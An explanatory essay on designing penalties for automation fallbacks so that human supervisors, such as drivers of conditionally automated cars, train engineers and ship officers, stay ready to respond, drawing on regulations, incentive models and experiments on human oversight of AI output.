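# Making fallbacks costly to keep supervisors engaged with automation

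## What happens when automation asks for help and nobody answers

Many automated systems do most of a job themselves and rely on a person, the supervisor, for the rest. The supervisor might be the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway, or the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps on its own. When the system meets something it cannot handle, it sends the supervisor a request to look, decide or take control. The supervisor may not answer in time, so designers usually add a fallback, which is what the system then does by itself. In a car, the fallback is normally a controlled stop. A safe stop protects everyone on the road, but it also gives the driver less reason to answer the request. Some regulators and manufacturers therefore attach a penalty to it, such as a forced restart or temporary loss of the function. Cars are the best place to study the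 problem because regulators have already set detailed rules for the requests and the stops.

### A safe stop in slow traffic

Drive Pilot is a Mercedes-Benz system that takes over the driving in heavy motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz tells American customers that they can play games or watch videos on the central display while it is active. When the car demands a takeover, the driver has ten seconds to respond, according to the television programme Good Morning America. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a halt in its lane, switches on its hazard lights, activates the emergency call system and unlocks the doors for rescuers. If nobody is hurt, the driver can then take the wheel and carry on.

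The driver ignored the car's request and, as far as they could tell, nothing bad happened. If another request comes while they are reading, they have a reason to treat it as optional. They are partly right, because the automatic stop made ignoring the request less dangerous than it would have been in a car without that function. But one uneventful stop doesn't show the driver the risk that remained. A stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle, and Volvo Cars' *Emergency stop assist*, which describes a similar function, advises drivers to move the car afterwards to a spot where it is not a traffic hazard.

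Another driver might be shaken by standing still among moving lorries while the car places an emergency call, and for some people one such experience could be enough to deter further neglect. The claim that safe stops encourage neglect is a prediction based on incentives rather than measurements of drivers, and it is weaker the more unpleasant the stop already is.

### What partial and conditional automation ask of the driver

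The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Unanswered requests for help are a problem at Levels 2 and 3.

Level 2 is partial automation. The system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system's mistakes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Level 3 is conditional automation. Within set conditions, such as certain motorways in good weather, the system does all the driving and the driver may stop watching, but must still be able to take over when the system requests it.

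SAE International explains the Level 3 duty by comparing it to responding to a fire alarm. People can react to an alarm without having watched it beforehand, as long as they are in a state to notice it. The standard calls this state receptivity, and it demands much less than monitoring.

An unanswered request therefore means something different in each kind of car. In a partially automated car, a warning to look at the road goes to a driver who has already neglected the task of watching it. The driver of a conditionally automated car was allowed to look away until the request came, and neglects the task only by failing to respond. The levels also describe the driver's role, not how the driver behaves, so someone who neglects the road at Level 2 is still the driver and keeps a driver's responsibilities.

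Level 2+ partial automation is currently growing faster than Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's updated 7 Series, and attributes the wider retreat from Level 3 to high cost, weak demand and slow regulation. Mercedes-Benz has left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class and EQS, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company is skipping Level 3 in favour of Level 4, but Auto.cz describes a new Level 3 version in development for speeds up to 130 km/h.

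### The names of the requests and the stops

The two kinds of car follow much the same sequence under different names. For conditional automation, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. The request for help is called a transition demand, a procedure for handing driving from the system to the human. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that aims to minimise risks in traffic and normally ends with the car stopped. A severe failure of the car or the system can also trigger this manoeuvre.

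*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation. The car's requests are warnings to put hands on the wheel, look at the road or take direct control immediately. If the driver stays disengaged through increasingly strong warnings, the car must carry out a driver unavailability response, which brings it to a safe stop. The result can closely resemble the Drive Pilot case. According to a Mercedes-Benz owner's manual for a partially automated car, a driver who keeps ignoring the hands-on warning sees a message that an emergency stop is beginning. The car then slows in stages to a standstill, applies the parking brake, unlocks itself and, if possible, places an emergency call.

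SAE International uses the word "fallback" broadly enough to include the human, who at Level 3 is called the "fallback-ready user". A narrower meaning is more useful for questions of incentive, where the fallback is what the machine does when the human does nothing. A Level 3 car may be able to reach a safe stop by itself in some circumstances, for example beside a clear hard shoulder, but the level does not guarantee it. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to at least attempt a stop whenever the driver fails to take over, which makes it easier for the driver to neglect the duty to do so.

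### Three reasons for taking less care

A driver may stop paying attention for several reasons, and three of them have established names that writers easily run together.

Risk compensation means taking less care because a safeguard has made carelessness less dangerous. A driver who keeps reading a novel when the car demands that they take over, because the car will stop anyway, is compensating. Drivers do this because of what they believe will happen if they lapse.

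Automation complacency means monitoring less because the system rarely fails. According to Digital Trends, drivers grow comfortable when the car handles routine driving smoothly, and staying alert becomes harder. The introduction to the United Nations' Regulation No 171 warns that the better the system, the more the driver is likely to trust it and the less the driver supervises over time, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". The IIHS, the American insurance industry's road safety institute, finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer and warns that it can make it easier for drivers' attention to wander. Months of uneventful driving could make a driver complacent even in a car that has no safe stop or other fallback.

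Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, as S&P Global explains, whereas the driver remains liable at Level 2. The Level 3 driver therefore has a financial reason to relax that the Level 2 driver lacks. But some losses, such as injuries, fall on people who made none of the choices, and no liability rule can transfer those injuries to the driver. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he was asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system engaged, which investigators have not independently confirmed. The California Highway Patrol said that such technology does not relieve drivers of responsibility.

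A thought experiment shows how risk compensation, moral hazard and complacency differ. If the safe stop were removed and nothing else changed, risk compensation should fade because carelessness would be dangerous again, but complacency should persist because the system would fail as rarely as before. If the stop were restored and the driver had to pay for every loss, the moral hazard would disappear, but a driver convinced that the system never fails would still not watch, because they would expect no losses. Finally, if the system made frequent, visible mistakes, complacency should shrink, but a driver who trusts the stop might keep reading instead of watching.

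Drivers can show risk compensation, complacency and moral hazard all at once, and an observer who sees only a lowered head cannot tell which belief is behind it. The distinction still matters when designing a penalty for the fallback. A penalty counters risk compensation most directly, because it restores part of the deterrent that the safeguard removed without restoring the danger. It works less directly against complacency. Serious failures are too rare to teach drivers to watch, but a driver who keeps looking away will encounter warnings far more often, so a penalty for ignoring them gives inattention a consequence that the driver actually experiences. It counters moral hazard by shifting a small, certain loss onto the person who chooses how much care to take.

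This reasoning doesn't cover drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes forward while thinking about something else. They may never trigger a warning, so they never face the penalty. The United Nations rule for partial automation states that monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess mental disengagement.

### Keeping the stop safe while making it inconvenient

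A designer can adjust a fallback's safety and convenience separately. Safety is how unlikely the fallback is to hurt anyone, which depends on things like where the car stops, how hard it brakes and how clearly it warns the traffic behind. Convenience is how little of the supervisor's time and effort it takes, and how little it limits their use of the system. The central idea of a costly fallback is to reduce convenience without changing safety.

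Making the automated stop more dangerous would be worse than making it more inconvenient. A rougher or less reliable stop might frighten some drivers into paying attention, but it would also endanger passengers, people in the car behind and a driver who has just had a heart attack. It would have little effect on complacent drivers, because they do not expect the stop to happen.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 shows that it is practical to separate the penalty from the stopping manoeuvre. During the manoeuvre, the car must head for the stopping place that reduces risk as much as the circumstances allow. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the car cannot move away without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the automation until they have switched the vehicle off and on again. The regulation gives no reason for requiring the restart, so it may not be intended as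 a penalty, but it works as one and takes effect only after the car has stopped.

A system that stops the car well when the driver doesn't respond may also be poor at keeping the driver attentive. The IIHS rates attention reminders and emergency procedures separately, and the two ratings often differ across the 14 partial automation systems it rated, on cars from model years 2021 to 2024. Systems from BMW and Mercedes-Benz, along with Tesla's Autopilot, received an "acceptable" for emergency procedures but a "poor" for attention reminders, which are meant to make an emergency stop unnecessary.

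Some features are both safety measures and inconveniences. The emergency call and the unlocked doors may save a driver who has collapsed, but they also embarrass one who was only reading a novel, and that embarrassment may be useful. A designer who saw the call only as a nuisance and dropped it to please customers would also make the car less safe.

### Drivers who will not respond and drivers who cannot

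Mercedes-Benz says Drive Pilot makes an emergency stop if, for example, a medical emergency prevents the driver from complying with the handover prompt. The car makes the same stop if the driver is reading a novel and doesn't respond. In both cases it detects no adequate response to its request, and both drivers count as "unavailable" under Regulation No 171.

Sensors can help narrow down why a driver has not responded. Under Regulation No. 157, the car must check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and must use signs such as blinking, eye closure and deliberate head or body movement to check that the driver is available to take over. Closed eyes suggest sleep, while open eyes and a turned page suggest that the driver is choosing not to respond. But a camera cannot record willingness, and some cases fit neither explanation. Good Morning America quotes one critic, Sperling,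 who says that some drivers can need up to 18 seconds to re-engage after giving up the wheel. Such a driver could put the book down at the first chime and still miss a ten-second limit.

Some drivers also never get the alert. Tesla's manual, as Digital Trends notes, warns that the camera-based driver monitoring will not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a highway in British Columbia, with two children in the car. If a camera cannot see that a driver's eyes are closed, the warning that depends on it may not sound.

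A penalty can directly influence a driver who is awake but unwilling to take over. When the request arrives, that driver can weigh finishing the page against the nuisance of a restart, and a bigger nuisance makes putting the book down more attractive. A sleeping driver can't make that comparison, so the penalty can only affect earlier choices, such as whether to set off at midnight after a long shift, take a break at the last services, or rely on the automation when tired. This influence is probably weaker, because the driver must remember the penalty and foresee the lapse hours in advance.

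The threat of a penalty can do even less to prevent sudden illness, except perhaps when the driver already knows of a condition that makes it likely. If the alert failed because of a fault in the car, the manufacturer made the relevant choices. Taking the function away from the driver in that case is a false penalty, because it punishes someone who was attentive or had no way to respond, and it doesn't repair the alert.

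## Working out whether a penalty is needed and how large

A driver who is awake and able to respond may stay ready without the threat of a penalty, because even a safe stop delays them. A penalty is worth adding only if that delay isn't enough to keep them ready. A simple calculation shows roughly when a penalty is needed and how large it would have to be. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

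### When it pays a driver to stay ready

Suppose a car asks for help now and then and stops safely if nobody answers. The calculation expresses effort, delay and penalties in minutes of the driver's time, so that they share one unit. It needs these quantities:

- v is what staying ready costs the driver per hour, for example because they can't doze or get absorbed in a book.
- r is the number of requests per hour.
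- q0 is the chance that an unready driver answers a request in time, and q1 is the chance that a ready driver does.
- L is the delay the driver suffers after an unanswered request.
- K is the penalty, which the car imposes after an unanswered request with probability d.

Readiness prevents r(q1 − q0) unanswered requests per hour, and each of those would have cost the driver L + dK on average. Staying ready therefore pays when

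v < r(q1 − q0)(L + dK)

For example, a driver might be willing to give up two minutes per hour to be free of the duty (v = 2). The car makes one request every five hours (r = 0.2). The driver answers 95% of requests when ready and 45% when not, loses five minutes for each unanswered request, and receives the penalty 80% of the time. Staying ready then prevents one unanswered request every ten hours. With no penalty, this saves the driver half a minute per hour, less than the two minutes they would give up to avoid the duty, so they have no selfish reason to stay ready. Staying ready becomes worthwhile for them when K reaches 18.75, an inconvenience they dislike as much as losing about 19 minutes.

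If the same car asked for help more often than once every 75 minutes, the delay would be enough without a penalty. If the manufacturer improved the car until it made one request every 50 hours (r = 0.02), K would have to reach 243.75, or about four hours. More reliable automation needs a larger penalty because being ready makes a difference to the driver less often.

Economists have found the same pattern among employees who check the work of AI systems: the rarer the AI's errors, the more a firm must pay people to keep looking for them. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and the school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their research. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. In its model, a worker can check an AI's answer or simply submit it, and the AI is wrong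 with probability p. If the firm pays a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More sophisticated pay formulas based on accuracy have the same problem, although the proven minimum rises more slowly. Random spot checks on ordinary tasks fail too, because the AI is nearly always right on those as well.

### Whether readiness is worth having

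The driver's calculation leaves out losses to other people, such as those in the traffic behind a stopped car or an ambulance crew called out for nothing. If S is the total loss to everybody, including the driver, from an unanswered request, readiness is worth its effort only when v is less than r(q1 − q0)S. With the numbers above, S must exceed 20 minutes when the car makes a request every five hours, and 200 minutes when it makes one every 50 hours.

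A stop that ends in a lay-by and disturbs nobody might do little more than delay the driver by five minutes. A penalty large enough to keep drivers ready to take over would then demand more effort from them than avoiding the delay was worth. The case for a penalty is strongest where an unanswered request to take over causes a lot of trouble for other people and very little for the driver.

A partially automated system can also make a mistake without noticing it, in which case it sends no request. A driver who is watching the road may catch that mistake, so counting only requests underestimates the value of attention.

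### The penalty as a deductible

Mark Pauly's 1968 reply to Kenneth Arrow on moral hazard in health insurance became one of the field's most influential articles, according to *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a history from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Pauly argued that patients who use more care when insurance makes it cheaper are responding to a price, as any buyer would, and are not behaving immorally. A driver who ignores a request from the automation can likewise be seen as responding to incentives rather than behaving immorally.

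A common remedy is the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) derived the best policy for an insurer that can see the accident but not how careful the customer was. If care makes accidents of every size less likely, the best policy always includes a deductible. If care affects only whether an accident happens, not how bad it is, and the insurer is indifferent to risk, a fixed deductible is enough.

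The delay and the penalty together work like a deductible on the safe stop. The driver keeps the protection but bears a fixed part of the loss each time they use it. Holmstrom's result also supports a flat penalty over one that grows with the damage, at least where the driver's readiness affects whether the car has to stop but not what happens during the stop.

A deductible also penalizes careful customers who are unlucky. Holmstrom's insurer accepts this and trades some protection for better incentives. A penalty for missed requests would likewise fall on a driver who misses one because of sudden illness, which is a reason to make it no larger than necessary.

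### The largest penalty a driver will accept

Drivers can also escape the penalty by not using the automation. Suppose it gives them a benefit worth six minutes per hour, and that the car wrongly penalises a driver once every 20 hours, for instance because the camera misreads their eyes. A ready driver's net benefit per hour is then

6 − v − r(1 − q1)(L + dK) − 0.05K

The driver gives up the automation when this falls below zero. The table compares that limit with the smallest penalty that makes readiness pay.

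| | One request every 5 hours | One request every 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness pays once K exceeds | 18.75 | 243.75 |
| A ready driver gives up the automation once K exceeds | about 68 | about 79 |

With a request every five hours, any penalty between about 19 and 68 minutes keeps the driver both ready and willing to use the system. This range disappears when requests become rarer than about one every 16 hours, so no penalty does both with a request every 50 hours. If false penalties were equally frequent for attentive and inattentive drivers, an inattentive driver would keep using the system until the penalty reached about 101 minutes and then abandon it, without ever finding it worthwhile to be attentive.

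False penalties cause nearly all of this difficulty. When requests come every 50 hours, a ready driver misses one only every thousand hours, so even a penalty of 243.75 minutes per miss takes only about 0.2 minutes per hour from them. False penalties take 12 minutes per hour, twice what the automation is worth to them. A 243.75-minute penalty would be acceptable only if the car wrongly imposed it no more than about once every 64 hours. A manufacturer with very reliable automation may therefore gain more from better sensors than from a harsher penalty.

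Losing users matters more to the manufacturer than to a road safety regulator. The IIHS found no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so a driver who switches it off in annoyance may be no less safe. Losing users is more serious where the automation does prevent crashes.

### Penalising inattention rather than missed takeovers

A penalty for observed inattention can be much smaller than one tied to takeovers, because drivers seldom have to take over from a reliable car, but an inattentive driver looks away from the road many times on an ordinary trip.

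The car that makes one takeover request every 50 hours could penalise drivers for ignoring warnings to look at the road instead of for missing takeovers. If an inattentive driver then gets one penalty per hour and an attentive driver gets one by mistake every 20 hours, paying attention is worthwhile once the penalty K exceeds about two minutes, and the attentive driver tolerates penalties of up to about 80 minutes. Making the car more reliable barely changes either number. Even if the camera wrongly penalised attentive drivers every two hours, penalties between about four and eight minutes would still work.

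Holmstrom gives a more general argument for using such observations. He proved that an additional signal can improve a contract for both sides whenever it contains information about the person's effort that the outcome alone does not. Even a very noisy signal can help, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. A camera's estimate of where the driver is looking does contain such information, but the camera costs money and its mistakes do harm.

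The same reasoning favours a smaller penalty when there is evidence that the driver was not to blame. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman is responsible for only some parts of a machine, and the best contract pays him more if the part that failed was not one of them. A car's record of a blocked camera or a faulty warning chime is similar evidence.

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but real drivers may respond more to the chance. Using speed-camera records covering more than a million cars, Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, found that after a ticket, drivers' speeding rate fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70%, while a higher fine added little. A speeding ticket differs from a nuisance imposed by a car, but the result is a reason to doubt that a rare four-hour penalty would deter as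 well as the formula predicts. According to *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009), making punishment more likely can reduce the total amount of punishment if offenders respond to the threat, because far fewer people then break the rule.

Conditional automation limits this approach because it allows the driver to look away, but the car can still penalise sleeping or leaving the seat. A designer could also add test requests. Yin and colleagues propose something similar for workers who check AI output. The firm inserts a few wrong answers, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus to workers who correct them. The worker's effort depends on the size of the bonus and how often the firm inserts errors, not on how often the AI fails by itself, so the cost stays finite as the AI improves.

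For the car that makes a real request every 50 hours, a designer could add enough tests to bring the total to one request every five hours. An ignored test should not stop the car, because stopping for a test would create a real hazard. The driver would therefore face the penalty without the delay. Staying ready would then be worthwhile once the penalty reached about 24 minutes, compared with 243.75 minutes without the tests, and a ready driver would accept a penalty of up to about 69 minutes. These figures don't account for the tests interrupting people who were doing nothing wrong. The tests would also have to look like real requests, and Yin and colleagues raise the same concern about whether workers can recognise the planted errors.

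### Making the automation less reliable instead

If reliability weakens the incentive to stay ready, an organisation might deliberately choose a less reliable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models when that would be rational. In the model, an AI has probability E of discovering which option is best. A person can also investigate, and is more likely to succeed with more effort. If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The person therefore has less reason to make an effort as the AI improves.

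The loss of human effort can outweigh the gain from a better AI. In a simple version of the model, the person wants exactly what the organisation wants, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. Without any AI, the person works hard enough to find the best option every time. With an AI that finds it half the time, the two together succeed only 75% of the time. With an AI that finds it 90% of the time, they reach 91%, and only a perfect AI matches the person working alone. This version overstates the person's ability, because it assumes that a sufficiently motivated person never fails. Athey and colleagues find that the organisation always prefers the better AI if people's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if their interests differ enough from the organisation's.

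"The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence" describes two ways in which an organisation might deliberately use a worse system. An "unreliable" AI succeeds less often than the technology allows, so people know that their effort will matter. An "antagonistic" AI leaves the final decision to the person but is biased towards options that the person particularly dislikes, which gives them a reason to find something better before falling back on its suggestion. The antagonistic AI is close to a costly fallback, since in both cases a person who neglects the task ends up with something unpleasant.

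But the antagonistic AI's suggestions are also worse for the organisation, whereas a penalty imposed after a safe stop need not make the stop any worse. Athey and colleagues deliberately left out pay and other direct incentives so that they could study who should make the decision. A penalty is one of those incentives, so their result does not show that an organisation able to use penalties should still prefer a worse AI.

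If a car's automation requested help ten times as often, the required penalty would fall from 243.75 to 18.75, but every additional request would be a real one that the driver could miss. Test requests provide most of the same incentive without adding situations that the car cannot handle.

### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people make less effort when an AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, at an average of about $40 an hour, to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could check each decision against a measured score. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

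The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three systems, assigned at random: one that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85%, and one that revealed the correct answer. They knew how accurate their system was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, receiving feedback after each decision, and then 32 more without feedback. The main analysis uses the last 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figure for each system is the average for recruiters without AI plus that system's estimated effect.

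| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Lower quality | about 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Higher quality | about 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed their AI's advice less often. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal more information, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

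The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is much thinner. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's advantage.

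Recruiters with the stronger system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the stronger system did not clearly make them "fall asleep" in the sense of being less diligent than usual. The weaker system made recruiters look harder. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick, which claims that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates slightly favor the recruiters with high-quality AI.

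Collins also asks whether the human would have done better by not checking the AI at all. Recruiters with the stronger AI were right about 74% of the time, but could have reached about 85% by copying its every answer. They fell short partly because they overruled it when it was right. Greater effort helps only if people can tell when the machine is wrong, and a penalty for neglect doesn't give them that ability. In the readiness calculation, the penalty raises q1 − q0 only for people who know what to do when they look.

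No direct replication appears to have varied the AI's accuracy and measured professionals' effort, but later work does confirm that adding a person often fails to help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, finds that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever was better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That is a small to moderate difference by the usual conventions. It could come from neglect, misplaced corrections or both, so it does not show that better AI made people lazier.

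Dell'Acqua's experiment supports one part of the readiness calculation, that people put in less effort when they expect to be needed less. It did not test a penalty. Every group had the same bonus, and Dell'Acqua only suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive.

### Habit, fatigue and misjudged risk

The calculation treats readiness as a decision the driver makes by weighing consequences, but much inattention is habit. Someone who picks up a phone whenever traffic slows may do it before thinking about any penalty, and would need repeated, prompt consequences to unlearn it. For such a driver, the size of K matters less than how soon the penalty follows the lapse.

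Fatigue changes the numbers during a trip. Late at night, the burden of staying alert might rise from two minutes per hour to four, and a driver who is trying to stay ready might answer only 70% of requests. In the car that makes a request every five hours, staying ready would then be worthwhile to the driver only if the penalty exceeded about 94 minutes, but the driver would stop using the automation if it exceeded about 17 minutes. A larger penalty therefore can't keep the driver ready, and the driver needs to stop and rest.

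Drivers also act on the risks they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Someone who thinks the car needs help every 50 hours, when it needs it every five, will ignore a 19-minute penalty that should be large enough. Someone who has never received a penalty may assume that the car doesn't impose one. The speed-camera results suggest that receiving a penalty can correct that belief, which is another advantage of small penalties that an inattentive driver receives early. Experiments are needed to test whether such penalties change how drivers watch the road.

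## Choosing which cost the supervisor bears

The readiness calculation measures every penalty in minutes, but two penalties worth 20 minutes each can work very differently. A driver hears a chime immediately but may not receive a court summons for months. Some penalties also fall on people who did nothing wrong, and some are hard to undo if imposed by mistake.

### Five kinds of cost

Annoyance is the mildest cost. A chime, a vibrating seat or a flashing display continues until the driver responds. The alert starts within seconds of the lapse, so it suits habitual inattention. Passengers have to put up with it too. A false alarm does little lasting harm because a glance at the road ends it, but a driver who hears many may learn to silence the chime without really looking.

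Delay, the time lost to an automatic stop or a forced restart, follows within minutes. A stop in a motorway lane also delays everybody behind the car, while a restart after parking delays only the people inside. Nobody can give back the lost time if the car imposed the delay by mistake.

Drivers who are locked out of the automation lose whatever it was worth to them, which may be a lot on a long motorway journey and nothing in town. They notice the loss as soon as they next want to use it. If the lockout applies to the car, it also penalises other members of the household. A manufacturer can restore access after a mistaken lockout, but the driver may already have made trips without the automation.

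Exposure means that a colleague, an employer or a parent learns of the lapse. That can happen within seconds, if an alarm wakes the captain, or at the end of the month, in a report to a fleet manager. Exposure deters only people who care what whoever finds out thinks. A mistaken report can't be fully undone, because colleagues may remember it even after the employer deletes it from the record.

Legal liability is the slowest cost to take effect. Most ignored requests harm nobody, so the supervisor usually never faces it, but it can be far larger than the other costs. A wrongly accused driver may win in court and still spend months worrying and paying legal fees. A fine or driving ban may also fall partly on the driver's family.

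### Delay: the locomotive alerter

On American railways, a device called the alerter monitors whether the locomotive engineer (the train driver) is still operating the controls. If the engineer doesn't answer a request from the alerter, the penalty is a delay to the whole train.

Under the federal definition, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an alerter runs a timer in the cab that the engineer resets by operating a monitored control, such as the throttle. If the timer runs out, a series of increasingly urgent lights and sounds prompts the engineer, who can still cancel the alarm by operating a control or using a manual reset. If the engineer does neither, the alerter makes a "penalty brake application", which stops the train.

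Section 229.140 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the timer's length, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, with a tolerance of ten seconds. That gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. A train running at track speed covers two-thirds of a mile in either case, so the formula in effect limits how far a train can travel before the next check. Below 20 mph, the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds.

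The rule also requires staff to test the alerter before a train leaves its first terminal, by letting the timer run out and confirming that the brakes apply. FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Alerters*, updated in January 2025, still includes this requirement. The test helps with deterrence as well as safety, because a crew that has just seen the brakes apply has little reason to doubt the penalty.

An unplanned stop delays the crew, may hold up other trains, and probably has to be explained. But the engineer can prevent it by resetting the alerter with a hand movement, even when not paying attention. At 60 mph, an engineer who touches no other control has to do this about 90 times an hour, often enough that it can become automatic.

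Two Norfolk Southern freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in August 1990 after an engineer ran past a stop signal. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep.

Crews can also defeat such a device deliberately. A dead man's pedal, an older safeguard, applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. After a collision near Hinton, Alberta, killed 23 people in 1986, a Canadian inquiry learned that crews commonly held the pedal down with a heavy weight. The locomotive was too badly damaged for the inquiry to determine whether its crew had done so that day.

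The Sugar Valley and Hinton investigations show that a person can satisfy the device without watching the line. They don't show how often this happens, because when a sleeping engineer met only green signals, there was no accident to investigate.

One improvement is to make the response harder to give by accident. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gives federal railway inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the alerter's timer. A manual reset shows that someone moved a hand, but checking that they had looked outside would take a question that only a person watching the line could answer, such as the colour of the last signal. Such questions would also distract an engineer who was already watching, so they would have to come less often than every 40 seconds.

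### Exposure: the ship's bridge alarm

An officer alone on a ship's bridge at night can fall asleep while the autopilot holds a course towards the shore. The bridge navigational watch alarm system calls another person instead of stopping the ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) as resolution MSC.128(75).

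The officer has to press a reset button at a set interval of three to twelve minutes. When the interval ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer doesn't respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there too. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. A third alarm calls other crew members 90 seconds later, although larger ships may allow up to three minutes so that either of them has time to reach the bridge.

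The alarms differ in tone and volume. According to the technical standard quoted by Selma Control, a supplier of these systems, the bridge alarm should alert the officer without startling them. Later alarms must be loud enough to wake sleeping people.

An officer therefore has about half a minute after the light starts flashing to keep the lapse private. Being found asleep by the master is embarrassing and could get the officer fired. Unlike a fine or a forced restart, this penalty also brings someone who can steer the ship. That helps just as much if the officer has collapsed, so this approach avoids much of the difficulty of telling drivers who will not respond from those who cannot.

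An alarm also burdens the people who answer it. On a ship with only two watchkeeping officers, a false alarm wakes the one who needs to be rested for the next watch. Repeated false alarms could tire that officer and make another lapse more likely.

The standard anticipates tampering. It says that the equipment should be tamper-proof so that no member of the crew can interfere with it, according to the maritime website Cult of Sea. But the system still has an off setting, and Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has investigated several groundings in which the crew had not switched the alarm on or had switched it off:

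- In March 2013, the chief officer of the cargo ship *Danio* fell asleep alone on the bridge, and the ship ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England.
- In February 2015, the officer on watch on *Lysblink Seaways* had been drinking and lost track of the ship's position. It ran onto the west coast of Scotland.
- In October 2017, the master of *Ruyter* left the bridge unattended, and the ship grounded on Rathlin Island, off Northern Ireland.

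In each case, a working alarm could have called someone else before the ship ran aground. Accident reports can't show how many groundings the alarm has prevented, because there is seldom an investigation when an officer is woken in time. They do show that an officer can easily escape the threat of exposure if he or she can turn the alarm off.

The automatic mode in the 2002 standard does not solve this, because it turns the alarm on only while the autopilot is steering, and the international safety convention for ships requires the alarm whenever a ship is under way at sea. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, reports that the IMO concluded the mode was not usable on a ship that complies with the convention and issued interim guidance against using it.

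### Liability after an ignored transition demand

British and German law both make it legally risky for a driver to ignore a conditionally automated car's transition demand, but in different ways.

Under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while authorised automation is driving. Under section 47, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Section 48 ends this immunity for anything that happens after the period for responding to a transition demand, which is a demand to take control, has expired. Under section 7, that period begins when the car communicates the demand.

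A user who loses the immunity is not automatically guilty of an offence. Section 49 treats the user as the driver, but does not attribute the car's behaviour to them if they did not bring it about. If the car stops properly in a lay-by, there may be no offence to prosecute. If it stops illegally and the user chooses to walk away, the immunity doesn't cover offences arising from the car's position.

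The Act also lets users keep their immunity after the deadline if the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Otherwise, a user who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the deadline had not passed. These rules reduce the risk of a false penalty when the car is at fault.

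Sections 46 to 52, which contain the immunity and its exceptions, were not in force as of the official copy dated 1 August 2024. In 2025, the British government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

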